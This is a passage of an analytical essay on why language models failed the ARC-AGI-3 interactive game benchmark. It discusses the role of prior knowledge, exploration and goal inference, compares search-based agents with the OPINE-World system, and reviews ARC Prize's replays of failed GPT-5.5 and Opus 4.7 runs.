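| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did, because players could no longer guess the goal by looking.

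ARC-AGI-3 is closest to the plain-block version. Its objects are still recognizable as objects, but players can tell little from their appearance about what they do. The designers removed knowledge that saves people a few minutes and kept the knowledge people can hardly play without. The relative importance of the two may be different for a language model, which has read about more keys and doors than any person has but had to find the objects in rows of numbers.

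The designers also wanted the games to be new, because a model might recognise a well-known puzzle even without pictures. The program-length test in the *ARC-AGI-3* report would count two games as too similar if each took 200 lines of code to solve and one program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both.

The designers made it hard to prepare for the hidden games by studying the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, and there is limited overlap between the mechanics of the two sets. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

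The program test measures how similar two games are to someone who already knows how to win them, so it can miss resemblances that would help a new player decide what to try. Liu and colleagues found that players drew on other games. One AI agent compared lf52 to peg solitaire, in which pieces jump over one another. Another treated ft09 as a form of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. Players compared the game with something outside it in 25.7% of successful human runs and 21.8% of successful AI runs. AI agents also recognised a mechanic before it first came into play in roughly 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 4% for people. These figures depend on what each player said or wrote down, but they do show that models still had some useful knowledge to bring to the games.

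### Whether models can reason only about what they know

The *ARC-AGI-3* report also has a broader thesis about reasoning models. Mike Knoop had already set it out in December 2025, in ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A reasoning model can automate work in a domain if the underlying language model knows the domain well enough and there is an exact way to check answers.
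2. Recent successes fit this pattern. Knoop's examples include the 2025 results in mathematics and programming contests.
3. A model's ability to reason is therefore tied to what it knows.
4. Human reasoning is not tied to domain knowledge in this way, so the models still lack something that people have.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, makes the stronger claim that the reasoning of leading models is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

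The successes alone do not show that models need the knowledge. Models that do well when they have both knowledge and checkable answers might also do well without the knowledge. Ruling that out requires cases where models could check their answers but lacked the knowledge and failed. The launch scores look like such a case, because the game shows the current level, so a model can tell when it has finished one. But the games also differed from a mathematics contest in that models had to explore, find the goal and keep track of a long series of moves with limited memory.

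*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on problems in PDDL, a formal language that spells out the available actions, their effects and the goal. When the researchers removed only the meaningful names, the models did worse but kept much of their ability, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the ARC-AGI-3 launch models. Gemini could evidently plan without familiar words as long as it knew the rules and the goal, so the lack of words alone is unlikely to explain its failure at ARC-AGI-3.

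The contrast with people is also too sharp, because people need prior knowledge too. When Dubey and colleagues hid all the visual clues about objects, people's movements became almost completely random, and many gave up. Knoop seems to have meant specialised knowledge, whereas Dubey and colleagues took away the kind that everyone shares. On that reading, people differ from models in which prior knowledge they depend on.

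Knoop blamed missing knowledge only in part. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a launch-day interview, he considered exploration and devising a strategy major bottlenecks even in Pokémon, which models have read a great deal about.

### Commercial games

By July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 but played commercial games well. The model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game from 2004, beaten the card game Slay the Spire and completed the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. It had also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, in a run that Ethan Mollick posted. The sequel came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised a guide to it.

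Like ARC-AGI-3, these games require the player to act, watch what happens and keep a plan going over many moves, but they give the player far more help. Characters in Pokémon explain where to go next, and the cards in Slay the Spire have their effects printed on them. A model that has read about Pokémon or the first Slay the Spire also knows what winning means before it starts. It could also take any number of moves, whereas under RHAE, every wasted move would have lowered its score.

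The harnesses differed as well. GPT-5.6 Sol played FireRed through a harness that showed it only screenshots. For both Slay the Spire games it used Codex, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's Standard harness did neither. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the model could search the web while playing Slay the Spire 2, which people had been writing about for months by then. So we can't tell from the comparison how much the words and familiar conventions helped.

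Two hobby projects come closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. Anthropic had announced that Claude Fable 5 could finish Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, and in July 2026 the blogger Qingze Hu tried to reproduce the start of that run. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports that the model received only screenshots and its own notes, and won its first gym badge after 1,785 turns. But although the prompt told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, it wrote the item name "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before the item appeared in the game.

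Hu then used the same model and harness to play a fan-made Pokémon game that was almost certainly missing from the model's training data. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that in 2,000 turns the model made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. The model also used the word "blocked" 905 times, up from 264. Hu ran each game only once and acknowledges that the fan-made game's opening maze is much harder, so knowledge may account for only part of the difference.

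The other project tested one of the launch models. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2, and What It Says About AI in Science* (2026) describes an evening in March 2026 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 played the newly released game. The author's harness sent them the full game state as text, along with the rules in English. The models played four games with a character introduced in the sequel and never beat the first boss. This character has a skeleton companion that absorbs damage, and the models never understood how it worked, although the harness described it every turn. Opus 4.6 got well into the second act with a character from the original game.

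The author notes that the older character is also simpler to play, and a handful of games is a small sample. Still, the result partly supports The Decoder's argument, since Opus 4.6 did seem to depend heavily on familiar material. It also suggests that adding words to ARC-AGI-3 might not have helped much, because Opus 4.6 had the rules of Slay the Spire 2 in plain English, with no frames to decipher, and still couldn't make sense of a new mechanic.

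### The same games, solved later

Later models solved the ARC-AGI-3 games without any added words or familiar pictures. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played well with the Standard harness and almost perfectly with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its reasoning. Neither harness gave the model any information about how the games worked.

Comparing runs of the same model is also useful, because what it learned in training stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled its memory. *Twin* (2026), an August paper about an agent that writes a model of each game in code, reports a larger change. A leading model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% in an off-the-shelf coding harness and 93.3% with the paper's own system. The paper concludes that "The difficulty is neither knowledge nor perception". The 93.3%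 is weaker evidence for this than the 61.1%, because a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 may contain some of its builders' understanding of the games.

These results count against the claim that models cannot reason without knowledge of the domain. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of games that ARC Prize had kept hidden, even with the Standard harness. The claim could hold only if "domain knowledge" included very general ideas, such as how objects move or how to test a guess. Models certainly used such knowledge. *Schema*, for instance, attributes its system's success to a harness that lets models put "their broad knowledge to use". But people need such general ideas too, so this version of the claim does not distinguish models from people.

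A more modest claim, that unfamiliarity made the games harder for the models of spring 2026, is still plausible and has some support from the Slay the Spire 2 test. Nobody has measured how large the effect was. One way to measure it would be to redraw the public games with familiar pictures and labels, keep the rules the same, and run Opus 4.6 and the other launch models on both versions. The redrawing would be the reverse of what Dubey and colleagues did to their games.

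### Whether training could have supplied the knowledge

Supporters of the broader thesis can reply that the later models simply knew more. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how this could happen. A lab asks a model to invent and solve tasks like those in a benchmark, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, and trains the model on the reasoning behind them. After enough rounds, possibly covering millions of tasks, a new task from the benchmark is so similar to a training task that the model hardly needs to adapt.

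ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the labs intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which matched green to 3 and magenta to 6. ARC tasks use this colour coding, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. If later models had trained on large numbers of similar games, small games with hidden rules would have become a domain they knew, and GPT-6 Astra's success would fit the thesis after all.

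This defence can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol improved without further training. If the model already had the knowledge it needed, missing knowledge had not held it back. The defence also requires a very broad definition of a domain. The designers built the hidden games to differ from the public ones and from each other, so training on similar games would mostly have given a model practice in exploring and testing ideas. If that counts as domain knowledge, almost any success can be credited to knowledge after the fact, so the thesis predicts very little.

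Stored knowledge can also do harm. *Workspace Optimization* points out that models bring strong expectations from arcade and video games. A model can learn a game in a few hundred actions if these expectations fit, but if they don't, each further action strengthens the misreading. This may have happened when models mistook ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris or Breakout.

Models still had this problem after their scores rose. *SciGame* (October 2026) asked models to discover scientific laws, some real and some altered to contradict what the models had learned. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 16.7% of attempts on one class of altered laws and 1.7% on another, even when it could choose what to observe. Models could work out many of the real laws from four observations, but not the altered ones. *SciGame* suggests that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered laws.

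## Exploring a game and inferring its unstated goal

A model has to check its expectations about a game by playing, which uses up actions. ARC Prize divides the actions in a playthrough into exploration, to find out how the game works, and execution, to carry out a strategy. A strategy needs a goal, which the player has to guess from the screen and from whether the level has ended.

People also use actions to explore. For each level, the *ARC-AGI-3* report compares the fewest actions any tester used at first sight with an estimate of the fewest that someone who already knows the game would need. It attributes the difference to learning the game. The launch models could have failed because they needed far more actions than people did to learn the same things, or because they learned the controls but still didn't work out the goal.

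### How the two tasks depend on each other

The game ft09 shows why learning the controls isn't enough. *OPINE-World* describes it as a set of answer squares placed around key squares. Clicking an answer square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and in later levels can also change neighbouring squares. A small pattern in each key square gives the correct colours for the squares around it. The level ends when every answer square has the right colour.

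A player can discover in two or three clicks that the squares change colour, but not which arrangement wins. Eight squares have 256 possible arrangements with two colours and 6,561 with three. A player who guesses that the patterned squares are a key can set the right arrangement without trying the others. The three public games in the 2025 preview all had goals of this kind: matching a pattern, carrying a matching symbol to an object, or bringing levels to marked heights. A player who looked for things to match would have started with a good guess in each.

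A player gets no confirmation of a guess about the goal until the level ends. Until then, each position that doesn't end the level rules out some possible goals. If all the squares have been red at once and play continued, "make everything red" is wrong. Finishing a level still leaves several possible goals, because many descriptions fit a single winning position. A player who wins by turning the last square blue can't yet tell whether the rule was to match the key, to have a certain number of blue squares or to click a certain square last. The next level's different layout should rule out some of these.

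A player also can't test a suspected goal without knowing how to reach it. In sc25, the player has to solve one pattern to shrink a piece so that it fits through a passage, solve another to fire a projectile that clears the way, and then move into a dock. Someone could guess immediately that the dock is the destination but be unable to check without first learning what the patterns do. But a player with no idea of the goal has no good way to decide which unfamiliar objects to try. When an attempt fails, the player may have the wrong goal, or may have the right one but not know a mechanic needed to reach it.

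### Who blamed exploration and goal inference

Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, is one of the commentators credited with this explanation. However, Geeky Gadgets, a technology site that reported on his coverage in spring 2026, attributes to him only the general point that the benchmark shows a gap in flexibility between humans and models such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The article itself adds that models have trouble inferring solutions without guidance and adapting to tasks with unclear objectives, but it doesn't name exploration as a separate weakness. As evidence, it cites scores that often failed to pass 1%, which don't show which ability the models lacked.

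ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the absence of a stated objective or instructions one of the benchmark's most significant hurdles. It attributes the gap between people and models partly to "limitations in exploration strategies, hypothesis revision, and efficient planning under uncertainty". These explanations are plausible, but the report doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

### Why trying everything doesn't work

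Clicking at random is an inefficient way to reach a goal the player can't work out. In games that allow clicking, a player has 4,096 cells to choose from on every turn. If the only thing that responds is a button five cells wide and five cells high, a random click hits it once in 164 tries on average. On a level with a 50-action cutoff, about three-quarters of players clicking at random would never hit the button. A player who can pick out objects has a much easier job, because one click per object is enough to see which of them respond.

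To check that random play would win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, ARC Prize wrote software that maps the level as a state graph. Each node is a position, or state, the level can get into, and each edge is an action that leads from one position to another. The software starts from the level's opening position, tries the valid actions and adds a node for each position it hasn't already reached. It stops when it has mapped the whole level or reached a limit on time or size.

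The graph makes it possible to calculate the chance of winning by random play. A winning position has a chance of 1, and a position in which the game is lost has a chance of 0. From any other position *s* with *k* valid actions, a player who picks among them at random has the average of the chances in the positions they lead to:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(s_i)$$

This kind of calculation produced the figure of exactly 1 in 355 for the first level of ls20. The graph of that level has three repeating parts because the player has three lives. For levels too large to map completely, a partial graph still gives bounds on the chance. ARC Prize also ran up to a million random actions on each game and required that they beat no level after the tutorial.

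Even a simple level can meet the 1-in-10,000 limit. If a level has four keys and the player must press seven of them in one exact order, random play succeeds once in 16,384 tries. The limit therefore rules out winning by luck but not by methodical search, in which a program remembers what it has tried and doesn't repeat it. The work such a search takes depends on how many different positions there are. *OPINE-World* criticises an earlier program on this point: it worked through untested actions frame by frame and did better than random play, but its work grew with the number of frames the game could show. An energy bar that shrinks with each move adds to the work, because a program that compares whole frames will treat a position it has already visited as new.

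### The search programs of 2025

Methodical search had its best results before the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* records a contest that ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025, in which teams tried to complete as many levels as possible across three private games. They could develop their programs on three public ones. ARC Prize received 12 submissions and tested eight on the private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists seven:

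| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a small neural network | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Search guided by rules and a state graph | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search using a graph of frames | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |
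| Fluxonian | Language model with a specialised programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play with a language model that used video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model; crashed often | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

StochasticGoose, which Dries Smit developed at Tufa Labs, used a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. The network learned by trial and error to predict which actions would change the frame, and the program favoured those actions. In vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. The program had no explicit representation of the goal and kept changing the frame until a level ended.

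Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, built a state graph as it played and discarded actions that changed nothing or led back to an earlier position. Whenever it completed a level, it worked backwards through the graph and labelled each position with its distance from the end. It used these labels to train a network that ranked actions by how likely they were to lead to the next success. This gave it a rough measure of progress, but only after it had completed a level by chance.

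These results show that a program can complete levels without working out the goal if it is allowed enough actions. The cutoff at launch did not allow enough, since it permitted only about 25 clicks on the first level of vc33, far fewer than the 350 useless clicks in that game. ARC Prize also admitted that some preview games had been too easy to beat by random search, and it planned to make later ones more resistant.

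The contest is weaker evidence that search was better than language models. The four search programs completed more levels, but Fluxonian scored higher than Blind Squirrel with about a ninth of the actions. Blind Squirrel took second prize because the contest rewarded completed levels. Tomas Engine scored slightly more for one level than Explore It Till You Solve It did for 12, presumably because it finished it quickly. The entries that used language models also took far fewer actions, so the results don't show how many levels they would have completed with more.

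These scores can't be compared directly with the launch scores. The games were different, ARC Prize calculated these scores from preliminary human data, and its description of the method doesn't mention squaring.

### Directing exploration at what the model gets wrong

The OPINE-World system, built at the University of Toronto, explores more selectively by using a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 set to high reasoning effort. The model keeps notes in English about what a game's objects might be, how they might work and what the goal might be. It also writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action. After every action, the system compares the prediction with what happened, and the model repairs the program if the two differ.

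The system can learn something useful from an action in two ways. It can carry out a plan that should win according to its current program. If the plan fails, the system has found an error that matters for winning. It can also test something the program doesn't yet explain, even if no plan depends on it. Such tests are important when a level requires a mechanic missing from the program, because no plan will ever use that mechanic.

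To choose what to test, the system groups its observations by type of object, action and surroundings, and counts the outcomes in each group. The games involve no chance, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. If a group has mixed outcomes, the system has probably left something out of its description of the situation.

Suppose that a player's piece has moved right on six presses of a key and stayed where it was on four. For each outcome *e* in a group *j*, the system estimates a probability, and then measures how mixed the group is:

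$$\hat q_j(e)=\frac{1+C(j,e)}{m+n_j},\qquad \eta_j=-\frac{\sum_e \hat q_j(e)\log \hat q_j(e)}{\log m}$$

*C* is the number of times the outcome occurred, *n* is the number of observations in the group and *m* is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12. η is a normalised entropy, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. Here η is 0.98, so the system searches for a property that separates the two outcomes.

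A wall to the right of the piece would distinguish the two outcomes. If the piece moved all six times when the way was clear and stayed put all four times when there was a wall, the system can split the group in two. It then gives each new group a simpler uncertainty score, 1 − m/(n + 1), where n is the number of observations and m is the number with the most common outcome. The scores are 1/7 for the clear cases and 1/5 for the walls, and they fall further with each consistent observation. The model can then stop bumping into walls and use its actions to test something less certain.

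The system similarly turns its current guess about the goal into a test that it can run on any position, and keeps the guess only if it agrees with the record of when levels ended and when they didn't. In sp80, the system planned a move to fill three cups at once. The move worked, but the level didn't end. According to the notes, filling all the cups "is NOT the win condition", and running out of moves couldn't explain why the level continued, because about 84 were left. The system later finished the game and scored 100%.

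The system can use its planner, which searches for a winning sequence, only after completing its first level. Until then, it has no confirmed example of winning, so even this system must get through the tutorial mainly by exploring.

### How much directed exploration helped

*OPINE-World* compares the full system with a version that lacks the uncertainty measure but keeps the notes, the Python program and the planner. Both played the 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, and stopped early if they took more than 500 on a single level. Another comparison, limited to 400 actions per game, added a third version that also lacked the measure and replaced its planned actions with tests of a random object 10% of the time.

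| Version | Action limit per game | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2,000 | 78.4% | 160 | 20 |
| Without the uncertainty measure | 2,000 | 58.2% | 126 | 12 |
| Full system | 400 | 66.0% | 141 | 13 |
| Without the uncertainty measure | 400 | 53.0% | 115 | 8 |
| With random tests instead | 400 | 39.5% | 106 | 7 |

Directing exploration at uncertain effects added 20 points, a gap that would be very unlikely by chance across the 25 games (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Random exploration lowered the score by more than 13 points compared with no extra exploration, so the gain came from choosing better tests rather than from running more of them.

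The largest gains came in games where the version without the measure never found a mechanic it needed. That version scored 0% on g50t and 5% on wa30, while the full system scored 61.7% and 100%. In cn04, it inferred that it had to dock several pieces together. It lined up all seven contact points, got no reward, and kept trying variations of the same idea. It had failed to model a button elsewhere in the game properly. The researchers read the records by hand and found similar exploration faults in 13 of the 25 games.

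In some other games, the measure did not help. In tr87, the system used actions to resolve uncertainties that were irrelevant to the goal. Its scores on bp35 and lf52 stayed below 5% with or without the measure. The measure ranks effects by how poorly the system understands them, and a poorly understood effect may be irrelevant to winning. *OPINE-World* acknowledges this and suggests that a better system would also consider which effects matter for the goal.

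Keeping a record of failed explanations also saved actions. In a separate test on the first three levels of g50t, at low reasoning effort, the full system needed an average of 217 actions over five runs, compared with 438 when it kept no lasting notes in English.

The paper says that the full system raised Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%, but the lower figure probably comes from a different set of games. It is close to the model's 1.4% on the semi-private set, while the system played the public set, where the model alone had scored 4.9%. The version without the uncertainty measure scored about 53 points above that 4.9%, through some combination of notes, code, planning and a higher action limit. Using the measure to direct exploration added another 20 points.

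Poor exploration is a real weakness but probably not the largest one, at least for Opus 4.8. Without the exploration guidance, the system still completed 24 of the 25 tutorials, compared with 25 for the full system. The gap was wider at the fourth level, at 16 games compared with 23. The launch models seem to have failed many of the tutorials, where this kind of guidance made almost no difference for Opus 4.8. But all four launch models predate Opus 4.8 and might have needed more help with exploration from the beginning.

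### Telling a model the goal or the rules

OPINE-World improves exploration and goal inference together, so its results can't separate their effects. A test could separate them by giving a model one missing piece of information at a time. If the unstated goal was the main obstacle, a launch model should play much better when told the goal of ft09, even though it would still have to discover what a click does. If the mechanics were the main obstacle, a list of them should help a lot and the goal only a little. Liu and colleagues' catalogue already contains the mechanics of every public game, so much of the material for such a test exists.

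The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that adding extensive human instructions to a harness can raise scores on the benchmark without improving performance elsewhere. It gives no figures for this. The instructions might include goals, rules, strategies or all three.

Banwait's written briefing for ls20 also explained the objects and how they worked, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement with it can't be attributed specifically to knowing the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at formal planning problems, which state the rules and the goal, suggests that discovering these was a large part of the difficulty in ARC-AGI-3. But Opus 4.6 struggled with Slay the Spire 2 even when given the rules.

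Later models did well without being told the goals. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that their program-writing harness received no rules and no stated goal. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the Standard harness, which doesn't supply the goal either. So withholding the goal did not make the games unsolvable for language models, although these later models may have been better at guessing it.

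According to OpenAI, no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard for the game cd82, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had got past the first level by late July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history. It still had to discover the goal for itself, so at least this model could work out the game's unstated goal when it had access to its earlier reasoning.

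## What replays of failed games showed about the models' reasoning

A score of 0% on a game doesn't show where the model went wrong. It may have misread the controls, guessed the wrong goal, or understood the game and then lost track of it. ARC Prize records every move in its test runs, along with the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works out what to do next. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 of these recordings from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had just scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set.

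According to the analysis, the models picked up a lot of information about the games but used it poorly. They identified what an action did but not how the game worked, mistook the game for a familiar one, or won a level without working out why.

### How ARC Prize read the replays

The recordings cover the public games, not the hidden ones behind the two scores, with about three runs per model per game. ARC Prize first wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer. It then had two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, check the models' reasoning against that strategy for failures. Next, it looked for failures that recurred across each model's games, and then compared the two models. Finally, a person checked the findings.

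A written strategy for a game lets an analyst check a model's reasoning fairly exactly. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket to face the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. The analyst can look for the step at which each part of this strategy first appears in the model's reasoning, and check whether the model ever combined them.

### Observations that never became a rule

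Opus 4.7 scored 0% on cd82, although it found most of the game's mechanics almost at once. By step 4 it had found the key that rotates the bucket, and by step 6 the key that dips it in paint. It never worked out that the rotation controls which side gets the paint, so the bucket has to face the right way before each dip. It might have found this out by dipping the bucket, turning it, dipping it again and comparing the results.

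ARC Prize calls this the dominant pattern, though its write-up gives no counts. It also draws the strong conclusion that the models fail "because they can't anchor their observation in a world model".

Its other example, cn04, fits the description less well. The player has to join shapes together, and at step 23 Opus correctly worked out that it should rotate a shape and then place it. But it thought the aim was to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was also following false signs of progress in the top row of the frame. This run also ended at 0%. Opus understood the controls but not the goal, so this looks more like a failure to infer the goal than an observation that led nowhere.

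### Games mistaken for other games

Both models kept explaining the games as versions of familiar ones. ARC Prize's list includes Tetris, Frogger, Pong, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a falling-sand simulator called Powder Toy. In cd82, GPT-5.5 reasoned in terms of sand physics and Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board. According to ARC Prize, the model would build a theory of the whole game from a local resemblance, then waste actions on things the game didn't contain. If so, the models failed because they applied the wrong knowledge, not because they lacked knowledge, as the thesis about knowledge-bound reasoning would suggest.

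In ls20, the player has to match a target's colour, shape and rotation before reaching it. GPT-5.5 suggested that the game might be "more like 'Breakout'", the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In the trace quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the model described a paddle and some bricks at the top, and suggested that the object in the middle might be the ball. According to The Decoder, this assumption left the model no chance of progress, and a person familiar with Breakout would almost never make the same mistake.

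The quoted sentence begins "Then again" and offers Breakout as one possibility. It doesn't show whether that idea came to dominate GPT-5.5's play. Evidence for that would have to come from its next moves, for example if it kept moving sideways as if steering a paddle, but neither ARC Prize nor The Decoder describes them. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on the game, but it could have done so for other reasons.

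People make this kind of mistake too. One participant whom Liu and colleagues asked to think aloud thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like the ones in Mario games, then rejected the idea after seeing what happened. A wrong comparison wastes only a few actions if the player drops it when it fails. The examples in ARC Prize's replays suggest that the models held on to theirs for longer, but ARC Prize didn't measure this.

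### A win on ka59 and what followed

The most instructive replay is Opus 4.7's run on ka59. The game has two characters and two target outlines, and later levels require the player to match shapes and push them into place. ARC Prize doesn't explain what a click does, but it describes the second character as switchable, so clicking on a character probably gives the player control of it. Opus's reasoning treated a click as teleporting the character it was already controlling.

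If that reading of the click is right, switching control is easy to confuse with teleporting. Suppose the player controls the character on the left and clicks on the one on the right. The next key press moves a character on the right, whether the click switched control to that character or teleported the active one there. To tell the two apart, the player has to notice that the character on the left is still there, or click on an empty spot and see whether a character arrives.

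Level 1 was forgiving enough that Opus could win without doing either. Opus took 37 actions to finish it and scored 2.04% for the whole game. Symbolica (2026), a company that built a system for playing the games, lists seven levels for ka59, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight. Opus earned about 57% of the credit for level 1, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. This was respectable play by the benchmark's own measure, and three of ten human testers didn't finish the level.

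Level 2 required the player to match the shapes and push them, so clicking could not win it. Opus adapted its theory into "click each target to fill it". If that were right, a target would be full after a click. The targets evidently didn't fill, but Opus kept clicking in what The Decoder describes as a loop, and the run never recovered.

Opus's wrong belief on level 1 is less surprising than its failure to drop that belief on level 2. The evidence on level 1 hardly distinguished the wrong belief from the right one, but on level 2 every click on a target did. ARC Prize concludes that models need to check explicitly why they won a level, or they will carry a misconception into the next. Such a check would have helped, but Opus could also have corrected itself on level 2 by treating its failed clicks as evidence against its theory.

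ARC Prize gives ar25 as a second example of Opus winning a level without learning the game, although Opus understood the main idea early. By step 4 it had seen that the movement was mirrored, and it cleared level 1. On level 2 it discovered the new mechanic, a mirror axis that the player can move, at step 227, but then it invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. Its score was 0.15%. Since ar25 has eight levels, that is about 5% of the credit for the first, so Opus must have used a little over four times the human number of actions on this tutorial level, despite noticing the mirror effect so early.

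Opus seems to have failed on ar25 because it lost track of something it had learned. Stronger models did this too. Liu and colleagues searched GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 runs for mechanics that the model had recognised and later lost track of. They found 55 cases among 221 recognised mechanics with the Standard harness, and four among 132 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved the model's reasoning. The two harnesses left different amounts of text to examine, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

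Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), a team at Amazon Web Services, independently encountered the ka59 problem. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* reports that their first agent won level 1 of wa30 using a theory of "pushable boxes", then failed level 2 by relying on the same theory. The agent, which kept its memory as prose, had also inferred a limit on its moves from a bar on the screen. It recorded the limit under a heading for confirmed mechanics and treated it as fact from then on.

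### Early commitment and no commitment

ARC Prize thought that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Greg Kamradt, who wrote up the results, described the difference in terms of compression, which means reducing many observations to a short rule that covers them. In his account, Opus 4.7 compressed what it saw into a wrong theory and held it confidently, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations at all.

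Opus and GPT-5.5 both played ar25 and ka59. On ar25, GPT-5.5 also named the mirror effect, but instead of building on it, the model kept changing its guess about the type of game, from Tetris to Frogger, Pong and the disc-stacking puzzle Tower of Hanoi. On ka59, it correctly identified the two target outlines and the second character that the player could switch to. This was a better description of the game than Opus had, but GPT-5.5 never committed to it, whereas Opus acted on its own description and won a level.

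If the contrast is real, Opus needed help reconsidering its theory, while GPT-5.5 needed help settling on one. As ARC Prize points out, the overall scores don't reveal this difference. They also don't show which habit did more damage. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hidden games, but both scores are so low that a few wins on early levels could account for the gap.

People sometimes played for a while without a theory. Liu and colleagues recorded 79 occasions in 144 human playthroughs when players said they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation for it, compared with 29 in 119 successful runs by later models. Of the actions people took to learn something, about 41% were exploration without a hypothesis, compared with about 11% for the models. One participant in lf52 had no idea what some new purple objects were and just clicked on them. Opus 4.7's early theorizing may be an extreme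 form of a habit that successful models share.

The contrast is still the weakest part of ARC Prize's study, because the two sets of traces came from different conditions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary tests, so ARC Prize used runs in a separate "analysis mode", designed to make the model describe how it interpreted the game and what it would try next. A model that has to keep describing its interpretation is likely to mention more interpretations, so the analysis mode could have caused some of GPT-5.5's apparent indecision.

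Analysis mode may also have changed how the models played. In the ordinary tests, GPT models usually wrote no notes for themselves. If the descriptions stayed in the game's history, GPT-5.5 had more information available in the runs ARC Prize analysed than in the runs it scored.

Opus's traces have a different problem because they may be summaries. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning. If ARC Prize's traces were also summaries, they may have lost some of the original hesitation, and a passing idea could read like a settled belief. The 37 actions and the repeated clicks on ka59 don't depend on a trace's wording, so that example is more reliable than general remarks about Opus's confidence.

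### The same mistakes in games that players won

ARC Prize analyzed what went wrong in failed runs but didn't do the same analysis on successful ones, so its study can't show whether the mistakes it found were what separated failure from success. A coding agent given the correct strategy and told to look for mistakes will probably find some in any long game.

Liu and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They counted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked in the 119 successful model runs, or about five per run. The models later corrected 451 of these, leaving 142 with no visible correction. So a model could hold a false belief about a game and still win, as Opus did on the first level of ka59.

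Human players reached only 15 such conclusions in 144 playthroughs, and corrected 11 of them. One participant in cn04 thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, and later found that clicking its white endpoint was enough. The difference probably exaggerates how much better people understood the games, because models write their beliefs as explicit claims, which are easy to check, while people thinking aloud leave a lot unsaid.

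Failed attempts are easier to compare, and the two groups look similar. People made 1,002 failed attempts at a goal or subgoal and the models made 822, about seven per playthrough in both cases. Both groups recovered from roughly nine in ten. This suggests that Opus and GPT-5.5 stood out more for failing to recover from mistakes than for making them.

Liu and colleagues' comparison also has limits. Its model runs used later models and more capable harnesses, and it counted only completed games, so the players must have overcome every mistake that would have stopped them. A better comparison would compare won and lost runs of Opus 4.7 on the same games, counting how often each mistake occurred and how long it lasted.

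### How far to trust the analysis

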